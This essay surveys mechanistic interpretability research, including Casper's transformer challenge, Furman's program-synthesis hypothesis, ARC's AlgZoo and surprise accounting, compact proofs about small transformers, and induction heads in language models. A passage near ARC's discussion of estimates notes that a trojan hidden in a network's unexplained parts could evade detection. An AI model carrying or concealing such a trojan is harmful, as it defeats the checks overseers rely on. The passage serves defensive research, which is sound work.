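The two accounts are more alike than they seem. Pushing both ends of a row towards 0 leaves a 1 only where neither push applies, which is an AND of two conditions. But the accounts do conflict about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected its variation to be mostly noise. When the later analysis averaged out all but two heads, the network agreed with the original on 98.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 92.9 per cent when every head was averaged out. Those two heads seemed to carry information about *y*, so their variation mattered.

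This also partly explains why the network made mistakes only near the curved edges, which had puzzled Casper. A simple statistical test could recover *x* perfectly from the residual stream after attention, but it recovered *y* only 78 per cent of the time. The network therefore represented the row exactly but the position along it only approximately. That imprecision does no harm in a row of one colour, where the network made no mistakes, but in rows that change colour it made mistakes near the change. A separate entry for each *x* also makes irregular bars easy to learn, because the training data include about 56 examples from every row and the network doesn't have to learn that the pattern comes from *x*^1.5.

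The later analyst did not run causal scrubbing, and admitted that the account might be wrong. As a check, the analyst hand-built a transformer that used a similar mechanism and reproduced Casper's rule perfectly. That proves the mechanism can work, but not that the trained network uses it. The analyst also pointed out that if this account is right and the earlier one is wrong, the earlier one passed causal scrubbing anyway. A milder possibility is that both accounts are incomplete and the swaps weren't sensitive enough to reveal what was missing.

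### Two readings of the result

Casper declared the second challenge solved with a qualification, since he had asked for the rule and nobody had found it. He thought work on hand-picked tasks encouraged a false belief that "deep down, under the hood, neural networks are doing program induction". If real networks mostly interpolate, researchers shouldn't expect to find algorithms like the one for modular addition in them. He predicted very limited progress from trying to understand such networks thoroughly. He also became more doubtful about *microscope AI*, the idea that people could learn new facts about the world by studying what a network has learned. Even a complete explanation of this transformer would not reveal the rule behind its data.

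One badly chosen task can't support such a broad conclusion, and Casper cited two other kinds of evidence. The first was that interpretability had proved difficult in practice, but we would also expect that if networks contained long programs in an unfamiliar language. The second was *neural tangent kernel* theory, which shows that under certain conditions, a very wide network makes predictions by comparing each new input with its training examples, and its internal features hardly change during training. The modular addition network is a clear exception, because its circles appear only as it trains.

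Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not think their result was a setback for interpretability, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and had worked it out. They also doubted that Casper's rule would help anyone predict the network's behaviour. Their first point seems right. If a network misbehaves, an engineer needs to know how that network works, not how an ideal solution to its task would work. Casper's rule describes the network wrongly on the roughly 180 pairs where the two disagreed.

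Their second point is doubtful, however. Casper's rule matched the network's labels on 98.6 per cent of pairs, while their two filters matched them on 97.4 per cent, even when the filters used the network's real attention. The rule therefore predicted the labels slightly better, although it did not describe how the network actually produced them.

The challenge also combined two tasks, finding the rule and finding the network's mechanism. In the image network, the mechanism was close to the rule, so finding one meant finding the other, but this wasn't true of the transformer. Casper's argument that explaining a network resembles program synthesis concerns the mechanism, and people found a good part of the transformer's mechanism by hand in a few days. But they found mostly lists, which grow with the amount a network has to remember. If large networks are like this, explanations of them may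 be accurate but too long to use.

### The case that training finds programs

The researcher Zach Furman made nearly the opposite case in January 2026, in *Deep learning as program synthesis*. He proposed that deep learning works because training is a practical way to search for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. He says versions of this idea are common among researchers at leading AI companies, and he doesn't claim it is new.

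Furman's model for such a search is *Solomonoff induction*, a theory of ideal learning from the 1960s. It considers every possible program that fits the evidence and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one. No computer can carry this out in full, and even approximations take exponentially long. He suggests that training reaches similar results by adjusting the network's weights a little at a time instead of trying programs one by one.

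He offers four kinds of evidence. The most direct comes from looking inside networks. Besides modular addition, he points to the image classifier InceptionV1, which learned to recognise objects such as cars and coffee mugs. Olah and colleagues (2020) traced how it builds complex features out of simple ones. A neuron for dog heads takes input from neurons for eyes, snouts and fur, and a neuron for cars takes input from neurons for wheels, windows and bodywork. The same edge detectors contribute to recognising many objects, much as parts of a program share a subroutine.

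The second kind of evidence concerns size. Mathematicians have shown that approximating *arbitrary* smooth functions takes an enormous number of parameters. If *d* is the number of inputs, *r* measures how smooth the functions are and *ε* is the permitted error, the number of parameters must be at least roughly:

*ε*^(−*d*/*r*)

With 100 inputs, a smoothness of 2 and a permitted error of 0.1, this comes to 10⁵⁰ parameters, yet real networks handle far more inputs with far fewer parameters. The functions they learn must therefore have some special structure. Furman thinks this structure lets them be built up in steps. In support, he notes that for some such functions, a shallow network needs exponentially more parameters than a deep one.

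Third, he cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on real labels and then trained the same design on random ones. Both versions learned their training labels almost perfectly, but only the one trained on real labels did well on new images. Furman's explanation is that training finds a short program if there is one and otherwise memorises the labels.

Networks with different designs and starting weights often represent the same data in similar ways. A linear transformation can often convert one network's activations into another's. Furman suggests this is because the networks learn the same few efficient programs.

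Only the first kind of evidence clearly favours programs over interpolation. A method that stores every training image and gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour would also fit random labels perfectly, and it would do reasonably well on new images only when the labels were real. Nobody would say that this method had found a program for recognising objects. Similar representations could arise because the networks learned from similar data. The argument from size rules out crude interpolation between raw pixels, but a network could first compute useful features and then use them to interpolate between examples.

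Furman accepts that looking inside networks has not settled whether they contain programs, because complete and convincing explanations are rare. But he argues that messy results don't show that there is no program. Jonas and Kording (2017) used methods from neuroscience to study a microprocessor running video games and failed to explain it, although it was certainly running programs. They could see single transistors, but the concepts that would have helped them, such as subroutines and variables, belonged to a higher level.

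This reply is fair, but if clean results count in favour of the hypothesis and messy ones don't count against it, no result from interpretability could refute it. The comparison also assumes what Furman needs to show, since everyone knew in advance that the microprocessor ran programs.

### Objections to Furman's hypothesis

One commenter pointed out that a network already is a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have the same length. The commenter suggested that Furman may have meant that training finds simple *functions*, whatever the implementation. Furman replied that there is a level between the implementation and the function, which he called the effective program. For instance, a network with many neurons that never activate behaves like a smaller network, although it has as many weights as any other network with its architecture. Two networks that compute the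 same function can also respond differently to further training.

Furman's middle level is the important one for interpretability, as the Clock and Pizza networks show, but he has no exact definition of it. Weights can change smoothly from values that clearly implement one program to values that clearly implement another, with no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. He hopes that singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, can provide a definition.

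Another commenter observed that training fails to find some very short programs. One example is a program that checks whether an odd number of *k* particular bits, out of *n*, are 1. It takes one line of code, but the work a network needs to learn it from examples grows roughly as *n*^*k*. With 100 bits, *n*^*k* is a million when three bits are relevant and 10²⁰ when ten are. The commenter also recalled an experiment that combined the answers to several easy questions about images in the same way. Networks stopped learning at about four questions, but they could learn with up to 20 if they were also given the answer to each question during training.

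Furman agreed and added an example. Cryptographers use short programs whose output looks random, and no training method that runs in a reasonable time can learn them from examples, because such a method could break the cryptography. Training therefore doesn't always find the shortest program. At best, it finds short programs that it can reach through a series of small improvements. This matters when looking for an explanation, because training may never have been able to find the most elegant program for a task.

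A third objection was that a network's architecture and its training images both affect how well it performs on new data. Small changes to the images, such as flipping or cropping them, can help a great deal. If a general preference for simplicity fully explained performance on new data, such choices should matter less.

A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab objected to the name because they thought *program induction* was closer to what Furman described. Furman kept "synthesis" because he believes training builds programs up piece by piece. After Furman explained the claim, the commenter found it almost too obvious to need defending. But they expected networks to be about as well organised as living things, which have many separate parts but also "a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". If that is right, networks could contain programs that are very hard to explain part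 by part.

Furman and Casper also compare different searches to program synthesis. Furman means the search that training carries out, and Casper means the later search for an explanation of the trained network. Both comparisons could be right. But if training has found a short program, researchers have a program to look for, which they can't assume if training has only interpolated.

### Observations that could separate the two views

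The lists in Casper's transformer offer a direct test. Three steps of his rule compare *x* with *y*, and each comparison can be rewritten as the kind of sum that the network's filters calculate. For example, *x*² < 200√*y* is the same as:

−*x*² + 200√*y* > 0

A filter could therefore represent this curve exactly by storing −*x*² in its list for *x* and 200√*y* in its list for *y*. If the lists followed those formulas, the network would have learned part of the rule, but if no short formula fitted them, interpolation would describe the network better.

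*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reports a check of this kind on individual neurons. Another step of the rule depends on whether *x* + *y* is below 133. If a neuron had learned this edge, its contributions from *x* and *y* should add up to the same amount at every point along it. For one neuron, the sums varied less than the contributions from *x* alone, but they were not constant. A second neuron matched one of the curved edges only very roughly. The network seems to have learned something between a formula and a collection of examples.

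In the comments, the analyst suggested that the network might use both a real algorithm to colour rows and interpolation to decide where the colours change. The analyst also proposed training the network for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether the lists became smoother. If they did, the apparent interpolation would be an unfinished program, like the one in the modular addition network before its jump in accuracy. If the network became nearly perfect while its lists stayed jagged, Casper would be right about this network.

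A second test would leave out a solid block of the grid that contains part of a curved edge. Casper left out a random half of the pairs, so almost every missing pair had close neighbours in the training set. In the middle of a missing block, a network that copied labels from nearby pairs would have few to copy and would probably draw the edge in the wrong place, while one that had learned the comparison would draw it correctly. Success would rule out the simplest kind of interpolation, but it wouldn't prove that the network had learned about squares and square roots, because lists learned from pairs outside the block might be enough.

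In larger networks, where nobody can inspect every list, researchers can do the equivalent by testing inputs well outside the training range. In their decompiling experiments, Huang and colleagues usually found a short program when a model still worked on inputs longer than any it had trained on, and found one less often when it did not. This suggests that whether a network contains a short program depends on the task and on how training went, and that researchers can get a good idea of whether there is one before they start looking.

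## How small must a network be before it can be fully explained?

The people who analysed Casper's transformer had no agreed way to tell when they had finished. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has proposed a strict test. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but did not succeed.

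### What counts as a full explanation

In ARC's view, explaining why a network performs well means producing a *mechanistic estimate* of its accuracy, one deduced from its weights. People normally measure accuracy by *sampling*: they run the network on many random inputs and count the right answers, which gives a good figure but doesn't explain why the network achieves it.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 test inputs. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that it nearly always returns 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs as 1s and keep 0 as the estimated average for the rest, until something in the weights gives a reason to change it.

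Some mechanistic estimates are very crude. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, "10 per cent" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC therefore compares an estimate's error with the error of sampling for the same amount of computation. This standard is hard to meet for small networks, because they take very little computation to run. The 432-weight network needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications per input. A laptop can run it on 10,000 inputs in well under a second, which typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to be as accurate with the same computation, on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, since a single estimate could be right by luck.

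The point of competing with sampling is to do better where sampling fails. ARC imagines a disastrous output that occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

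### Counting surprise

ARC's other test, *surprise accounting*, is stricter. It measures, in bits, how much of a network's behaviour still looks like luck after an explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the idea with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and returns TRUE for all 256 combinations.

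| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which returns TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 bit | 106 bits | 107 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, and it joins two halves that always give opposite answers | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last explanation tak 23 bits because it relies on 23 facts about the gates, each of which could have been different. Nothing remains to be explained, since "this or its opposite" is always true.

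A total surprise of 23 bits is only meaningful when compared with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Keeping the best of 1,024 random networks is 10 bits of selection, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of selection that training applied. Nobody knows exactly how many bits training applied, but it can't be more than the number needed to store the weights.

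This gives a way to judge the long lists of numbers that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found in Casper's transformer. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has less total surprise. If a formula could generate the lists, the lists would not be a full explanation.

### A network with ten weights

The three networks that ARC describes in detail are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest handles lists of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has two neurons, which both start at 0. After analysing the trained network, its researchers wrote an ideal version by hand. For each number *x* that it reads, it updates both neurons at once:

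new h₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x)

new h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)

At the end, the first position scores h₁ − h₂ and the second scores h₂ − h₁. For the list (3, 1), the steps are:

| Number read | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ReLU(3) = 3 | ReLU(−3) = 0 |
| 1 | ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 | ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2 |

The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which is right.

This version is easy to prove correct. After it reads the first number, *a*, the difference h₁ − h₂ equals *a*, whether *a* is positive or negative. After it reads the second number, *b*, the neurons hold ReLU(*b* − *a*) and ReLU(*a* − *b*). The scores are then *b* − *a* and *a* − *b*, so the second position scores higher exactly when *b* is smaller.

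The trained network has less tidy weights and makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000. To explain this figure, ARC used the fact that a ReLU network is linear for as long as the same neurons stay switched on. If every pair (*a*, *b*) is a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at (0, 0). Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first position's is:

*pa* − *qb*

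Here *p* and *q* are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, the network gives the right answer because whichever of *p* and *q* needs to be larger is larger. The other two wedges contain the line *a* = *b*, where the right answer changes. In those wedges *p* and *q* should be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048.

That small mismatch tilts the line where the network changes its answer by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The tilt creates a thin sliver of wrong answers on each side of (0, 0), and together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians, so the share of wrong answers is:

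(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The share of the circle equals the share of the lists because the test lists come from a distribution that favours no direction. The result is very close to the measured error rate and took only a handful of calculations. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them
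- 4 bits for which of *p* and *q* is larger in four of the wedges
- 22 bits for the two cases in which *p* and *q* are nearly equal

It considers this a full understanding because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to make *p* and *q* match so closely. The 40-bit figure is a judgement, not a measurement. The true number could be lower, and the only firm upper limit is 320 bits, if the computer stores each weight in 32 bits.

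### Why checking every piece stops working

This analysis means checking the six wedges one at a time. That soon becomes impossible with longer lists and more neurons, because every neuron is either on or off at each step, and each combination of settings can give the network a different linear formula.

| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the list | On/off settings | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
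| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 160 | About 10⁴⁸ |

Many of these combinations never occur, which is why the smallest network has only six wedges. But the number that do can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, because each step can cut every existing piece into several. If each step tripled the number of pieces, ten steps would produce 59,049. The 432 weights take up about 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation with just one bit of surprise per piece would be about four times as long as the weights.

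ARC got further with the 32-weight network by looking for approximate symmetries, which let it check one piece and apply the result to others that behave almost identically. The network is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Two ways of estimating this accuracy, which use different symmetries, do roughly as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The researchers think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

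### What stopped the analysis at 432 weights

The 432-weight network handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could not check every piece, so it looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to be almost isolated from the rest. Their approximate rules are:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. With the list 2, 5, 3, 9, they hold:

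| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. At every step, the network repeats the method that the two-neuron network in the first section used to find the larger of two numbers.

Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the latest number and the largest in the list so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the next-to-last number, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the list 2, 5, 3, 9, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out any other number still gives 9. ARC extended the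 idea and built by hand a 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time.

The analysis of the trained network went little further, for three reasons:

- Most of the other 11 neurons have strong connections to many others, so there was no small group to study separately.
- The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons with neurons in the hand-built network. The match could never have been exact, since the trained network has only 16.
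- They treated weights that were close to 0 or 1 as if they were exactly 0 or 1, and did not keep track of the resulting errors. These errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others.

The hand-built network shows one good way to do the task, but nobody can yet deduce from the trained network's weights why it gets about one list in 21 wrong. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

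### Attempts by readers

Readers attempted the challenge in the comments. One found that a simple formula closely predicted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula combined the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest had appeared. The reader acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard.

Another reader, Keane, set every number in the list to zero except the largest two, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so the other eight numbers must cause its mistakes. The simplified lists are also much easier to analyse, because the two numbers can occupy only 90 pairs of positions, compared with 10⁴⁸ conceivable combinations of on/off settings. For each pair, Keane worked out which neurons would be on at each step and combined the later steps into one linear operation. However, the network makes no mistakes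 on these lists, so an estimate of its accuracy on the original lists would have to include the other eight numbers. A respondent asked Keane to turn the account into such an estimate, deducing from the weights what Keane had so far observed by running the network.

Nobody appears to have met the challenge since then. When ARC announced a prize contest later in 2026, it still described the problem as challenging for trained networks, "even for tiny models". Contestants estimate the average output of networks with random weights, a problem ARC hopes to solve first.

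### Proofs about a small transformer

Understanding a network can lead to a guarantee as well as a mechanistic estimate, which is a best guess. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights, and on average they were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 22 gets about 12 times as much attention as a 20.

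The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of proof, each giving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They estimated each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out. The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. A much shorter one uses the fact that an attention head produces a weighted average. For example, the network must be right on the list 7, 20, 3, 11 if it is right on every list that combines the 20 and the final 11 with only one of the other two numbers, such as 7, 20, 7, 11. The computer therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the rule that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and assume the worst case for numbers well below the largest.

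| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the rule about size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. But for a given length, more understanding led to a stronger guarantee. The 70.2 per cent proof uses a trick that separates the parts of the calculation that vary a lot from those that barely vary. Without it, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9 per cent. Proofs that treated attention as depending only on size also tended to give better guarantees for networks that followed this rule more closely. Gross and colleagues suggest using such guarantees to grade how faithful an explanation is.

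This method is hard to use on larger networks mainly because a proof must cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. They will mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around 10 in either direction, but a proof must allow for 100 unless someone can show why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix in a one-layer network's attention calculation, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

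ARC, which funded this work, concluded that proofs would be impractical for large networks. It instead makes estimates that assume unexplained parts of a network are unrelated until someone finds a connection. People reason this way about the digits of π when they expect one in ten to be a 0, although nobody has proved it. For the same transformers, an estimate based roughly on the proof with three different numbers came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

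But an estimate can be badly wrong if it misses something. A trojan is the kind of hidden connection that this method would assume is absent by default. ARC hopes to guard against this by searching thoroughly for structure, and by building the explanation while the network trains so that it has a chance to include any trojan. No one knows whether that would work on a real network.

### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

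The transformers have about 19 times as many weights as the recurrent network that ARC could not fully explain, yet researchers understood them well enough to prove useful things about them. The modular addition network is also far larger than anything in AlgZoo. In each of these larger networks, one simple mechanism accounts for most of the behavior, so a researcher can learn a lot by finding it.

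Networks with random weights provide stronger evidence for the same point. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that estimates such a network's average output without running it. The method treats each layer's activations as roughly normally distributed and tracks the most important departures from this. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have more than 300,000 weights, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It doesn't yet work on trained networks, because training can increase the importance of departures it doesn't track.

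So a random network with 300,000 weights is easier to handle in this way than a trained one with 432. Training is probably only part of the reason, because the 432-weight network is also recurrent. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder even with random weights, because they use the same weights at every step.

The trained network may also be hard to explain partly *because* it is small. It has only 16 neurons for a task that takes 22 in the hand-built version, so each neuron may have to serve several functions. Keane's finding that the network relies on nearly all its neurons is consistent with this. Researchers could test the idea by training networks with 22, 50 and 100 neurons on the same task and comparing how much of each they can explain.

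The answer would affect how far findings from AlgZoo apply to language models. ARC argues that because language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. But a language model with more neurons to spare might find the second-largest number in a simpler way. Language models also have many other tasks, though, and superposition suggests that they are short of capacity too.

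### Far off, or the wrong target

ARC thinks that networks with a few hundred weights probably need to become easy to understand before people can fully understand models with billions. By ARC's own standard, people are a long way from that. Better methods could change that quickly, but extending the present analysis by hand won't, because it has already stalled on a network that fits on one page.

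Researchers who want to understand networks may reject the standard itself, because it doesn't require anyone to understand anything. ARC expects that a full explanation could be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people, and that an algorithm would read it instead. An unreadable file would pass the test if it gave accurate estimates, even though a clear account of neurons 2 and 4 fails. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

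*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a broader view. It lists several qualities of a good explanation, including precision, accuracy and simplicity, and describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations that researchers have found by other methods. The guarantee is then a score for the explanation, whereas ARC treats the estimate itself as the explanation. On the broader view, the running maximum in neurons 2 and 4 can count as a real discovery, even though nobody has used it to calculate the network's accuracy.

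Sampling already measures average accuracy with little compute, so the effort to explain it is mainly practice for questions that sampling can't answer, such as how likely a network is to do something disastrous but extremely rare. On random networks, ARC's method sometimes estimated the probability of a rare output to within 30 per cent, even when that probability was 100 times too low for sampling to detect with similar effort. The method didn't require anyone to understand those networks first. ARC now concentrates more on competing with sampling than on full understanding, which it generally considers harder.

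Most questions about a network, perhaps even those about rare risks, therefore don't require a full understanding of it. Ruling out a trojan is still the hard case, because one could be hidden in any part that remains unexplained, and most of the neurons in the 432-weight network remain unexplained.

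## Do mechanisms found in toy models appear in real language models?

Some mechanisms first found in toy models do appear in real language models, but they usually explain a smaller share of what those models do. A mechanism has fully transferred if it meets three conditions:

- The language model contains the same mechanism, and not just a part that behaves similarly.
- The mechanism causes the behaviour in question, so interfering with it changes the behaviour.
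- The mechanism accounts for most of that behaviour.

Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others. A model might contain a mechanism for copying names and still retrieve a particular name from its weights. The mechanism is then present but doesn't cause that answer. If removing the mechanism lowers accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent, it is one cause among several.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

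An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier and A has just appeared again, the head predicts B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found such heads in a two-layer transformer with no MLPs.

To choose where to look, an attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and attends most where they match best. An induction head needs help from a head in the layer below, which marks every position with the token that came before it. Suppose the text so far is "blue fox ran blue":

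| Position | Token | What the first head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | Nothing useful |
| 2 | fox | "The previous token was *blue*" |
| 3 | ran | "The previous token was *fox*" |
| 4 | blue | "The previous token was *ran*" |

At position 4, the induction head finds the position marked "the previous token was *blue*", which is position 2, and copies the token there, so the model predicts "fox". A one-layer model can't do this, because the induction head needs the first head's output from an earlier layer. One-layer models instead learned something like a large lookup table, which adjusts the probability of the next token based on the current token and one earlier token.

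Elhage and colleagues also ran the two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though the model could not have seen those sequences in training, so the heads had learned a general rule. The weights showed both the matching and the copying that the explanation requires.

### From small models to large ones

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning* in large language models, meaning how much better a model predicts as it reads more of a text. They measured this by comparing a model's *loss* at the 50th and 500th tokens. Loss is higher the less probability the model gives to the correct token. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion weights.

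Every model with more than one layer changed suddenly early in training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. In one-layer models, they never formed and in-context learning hardly developed.

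The models' mistakes changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "Dursley", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence is correlational. At this point in training, models might learn many ways to combine heads from different layers, and induction heads might be only one of the results. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, so they could not time the changes precisely.

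Two experiments tested the causal claim more directly. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of transformers so that each key could mix information from a position and the one before it:

new key at position *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Training set the value of *s* for each head. This removed the need for a helper head, so even a one-layer model could form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

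In the second experiment, they removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing the heads still did clear damage, but it was harder to tell how much of the in-context learning they accounted for. They had no ablations for their full-scale models. They graded their evidence as follows:

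| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case for large models relied partly on induction heads that did more than copy. In the 13-billion-weight model, one head attended to the matching words in another language during translation. Another helped to label phrases such as "purple snake" by attending to earlier phrases of the same type, here a colour and an animal. About 65 per cent of its attention went to the right places. Both heads also copied random sequences, which suggests that large models may use a looser form of induction that matches tokens by meaning. But the researchers could not work out from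 the weights how these heads worked.

### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because analysing the weights of large models was too hard. This test makes it easy to show that a large model has a head that behaves like an induction head, but it does not show whether the head uses the same mechanism as one in a toy model.

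They saw signs of a different method in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its *position*. The induction head then attends to the next position. In "blue fox ran blue", it receives position 1, where "blue" first appeared, and attends to position 2. The prediction is the same, but someone who searched GPT-2's weights only for the two-layer model's mechanism could miss this one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs.

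Later work has run some of the missing ablations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm. For this kind of task, induction heads cause most of the behaviour.

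*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but the heads don't work alone. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Removing a whole MLP probably damages much else besides copying, so this doesn't show that the MLP does more of the copying, only that an account of the heads alone is incomplete.

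Larger models may also have more ways to compensate. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), some induction heads in a 160-million-weight model grew weaker while others grew stronger, whereas the heads in a 14-million-weight model mostly changed in the same direction. If heads can compensate for one another, removing them one at a time will make each look less important than it is.

### Which heads learn from examples?

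People often use "in-context learning" to mean that a model can do a task on a new input after seeing a few examples in the prompt. This is more specific than making better predictions late in a text. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model should continue with "Lima". An induction head that only copies can't produce this answer, because "Lima" doesn't appear in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) describes heads that seem better suited to this job. Their combined output, called a *function vector*, represents the task, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

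In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and removed 1 to 20 per cent of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. At first, removing either kind did more damage than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did the most.

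But this comparison was misleading. Few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent on both measures, and in seven of the models none did. Even so, a typical function-vector head scored higher on the induction measure than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, so removing many induction heads also removed some function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test, but left the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it considerably, and the difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-weight model the two kinds mattered about equally, so someone who studied only that model would have had no reason to expect the result in larger models.

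Olsson and colleagues had measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, so this doesn't directly contradict their work. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no clear effect on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablations.

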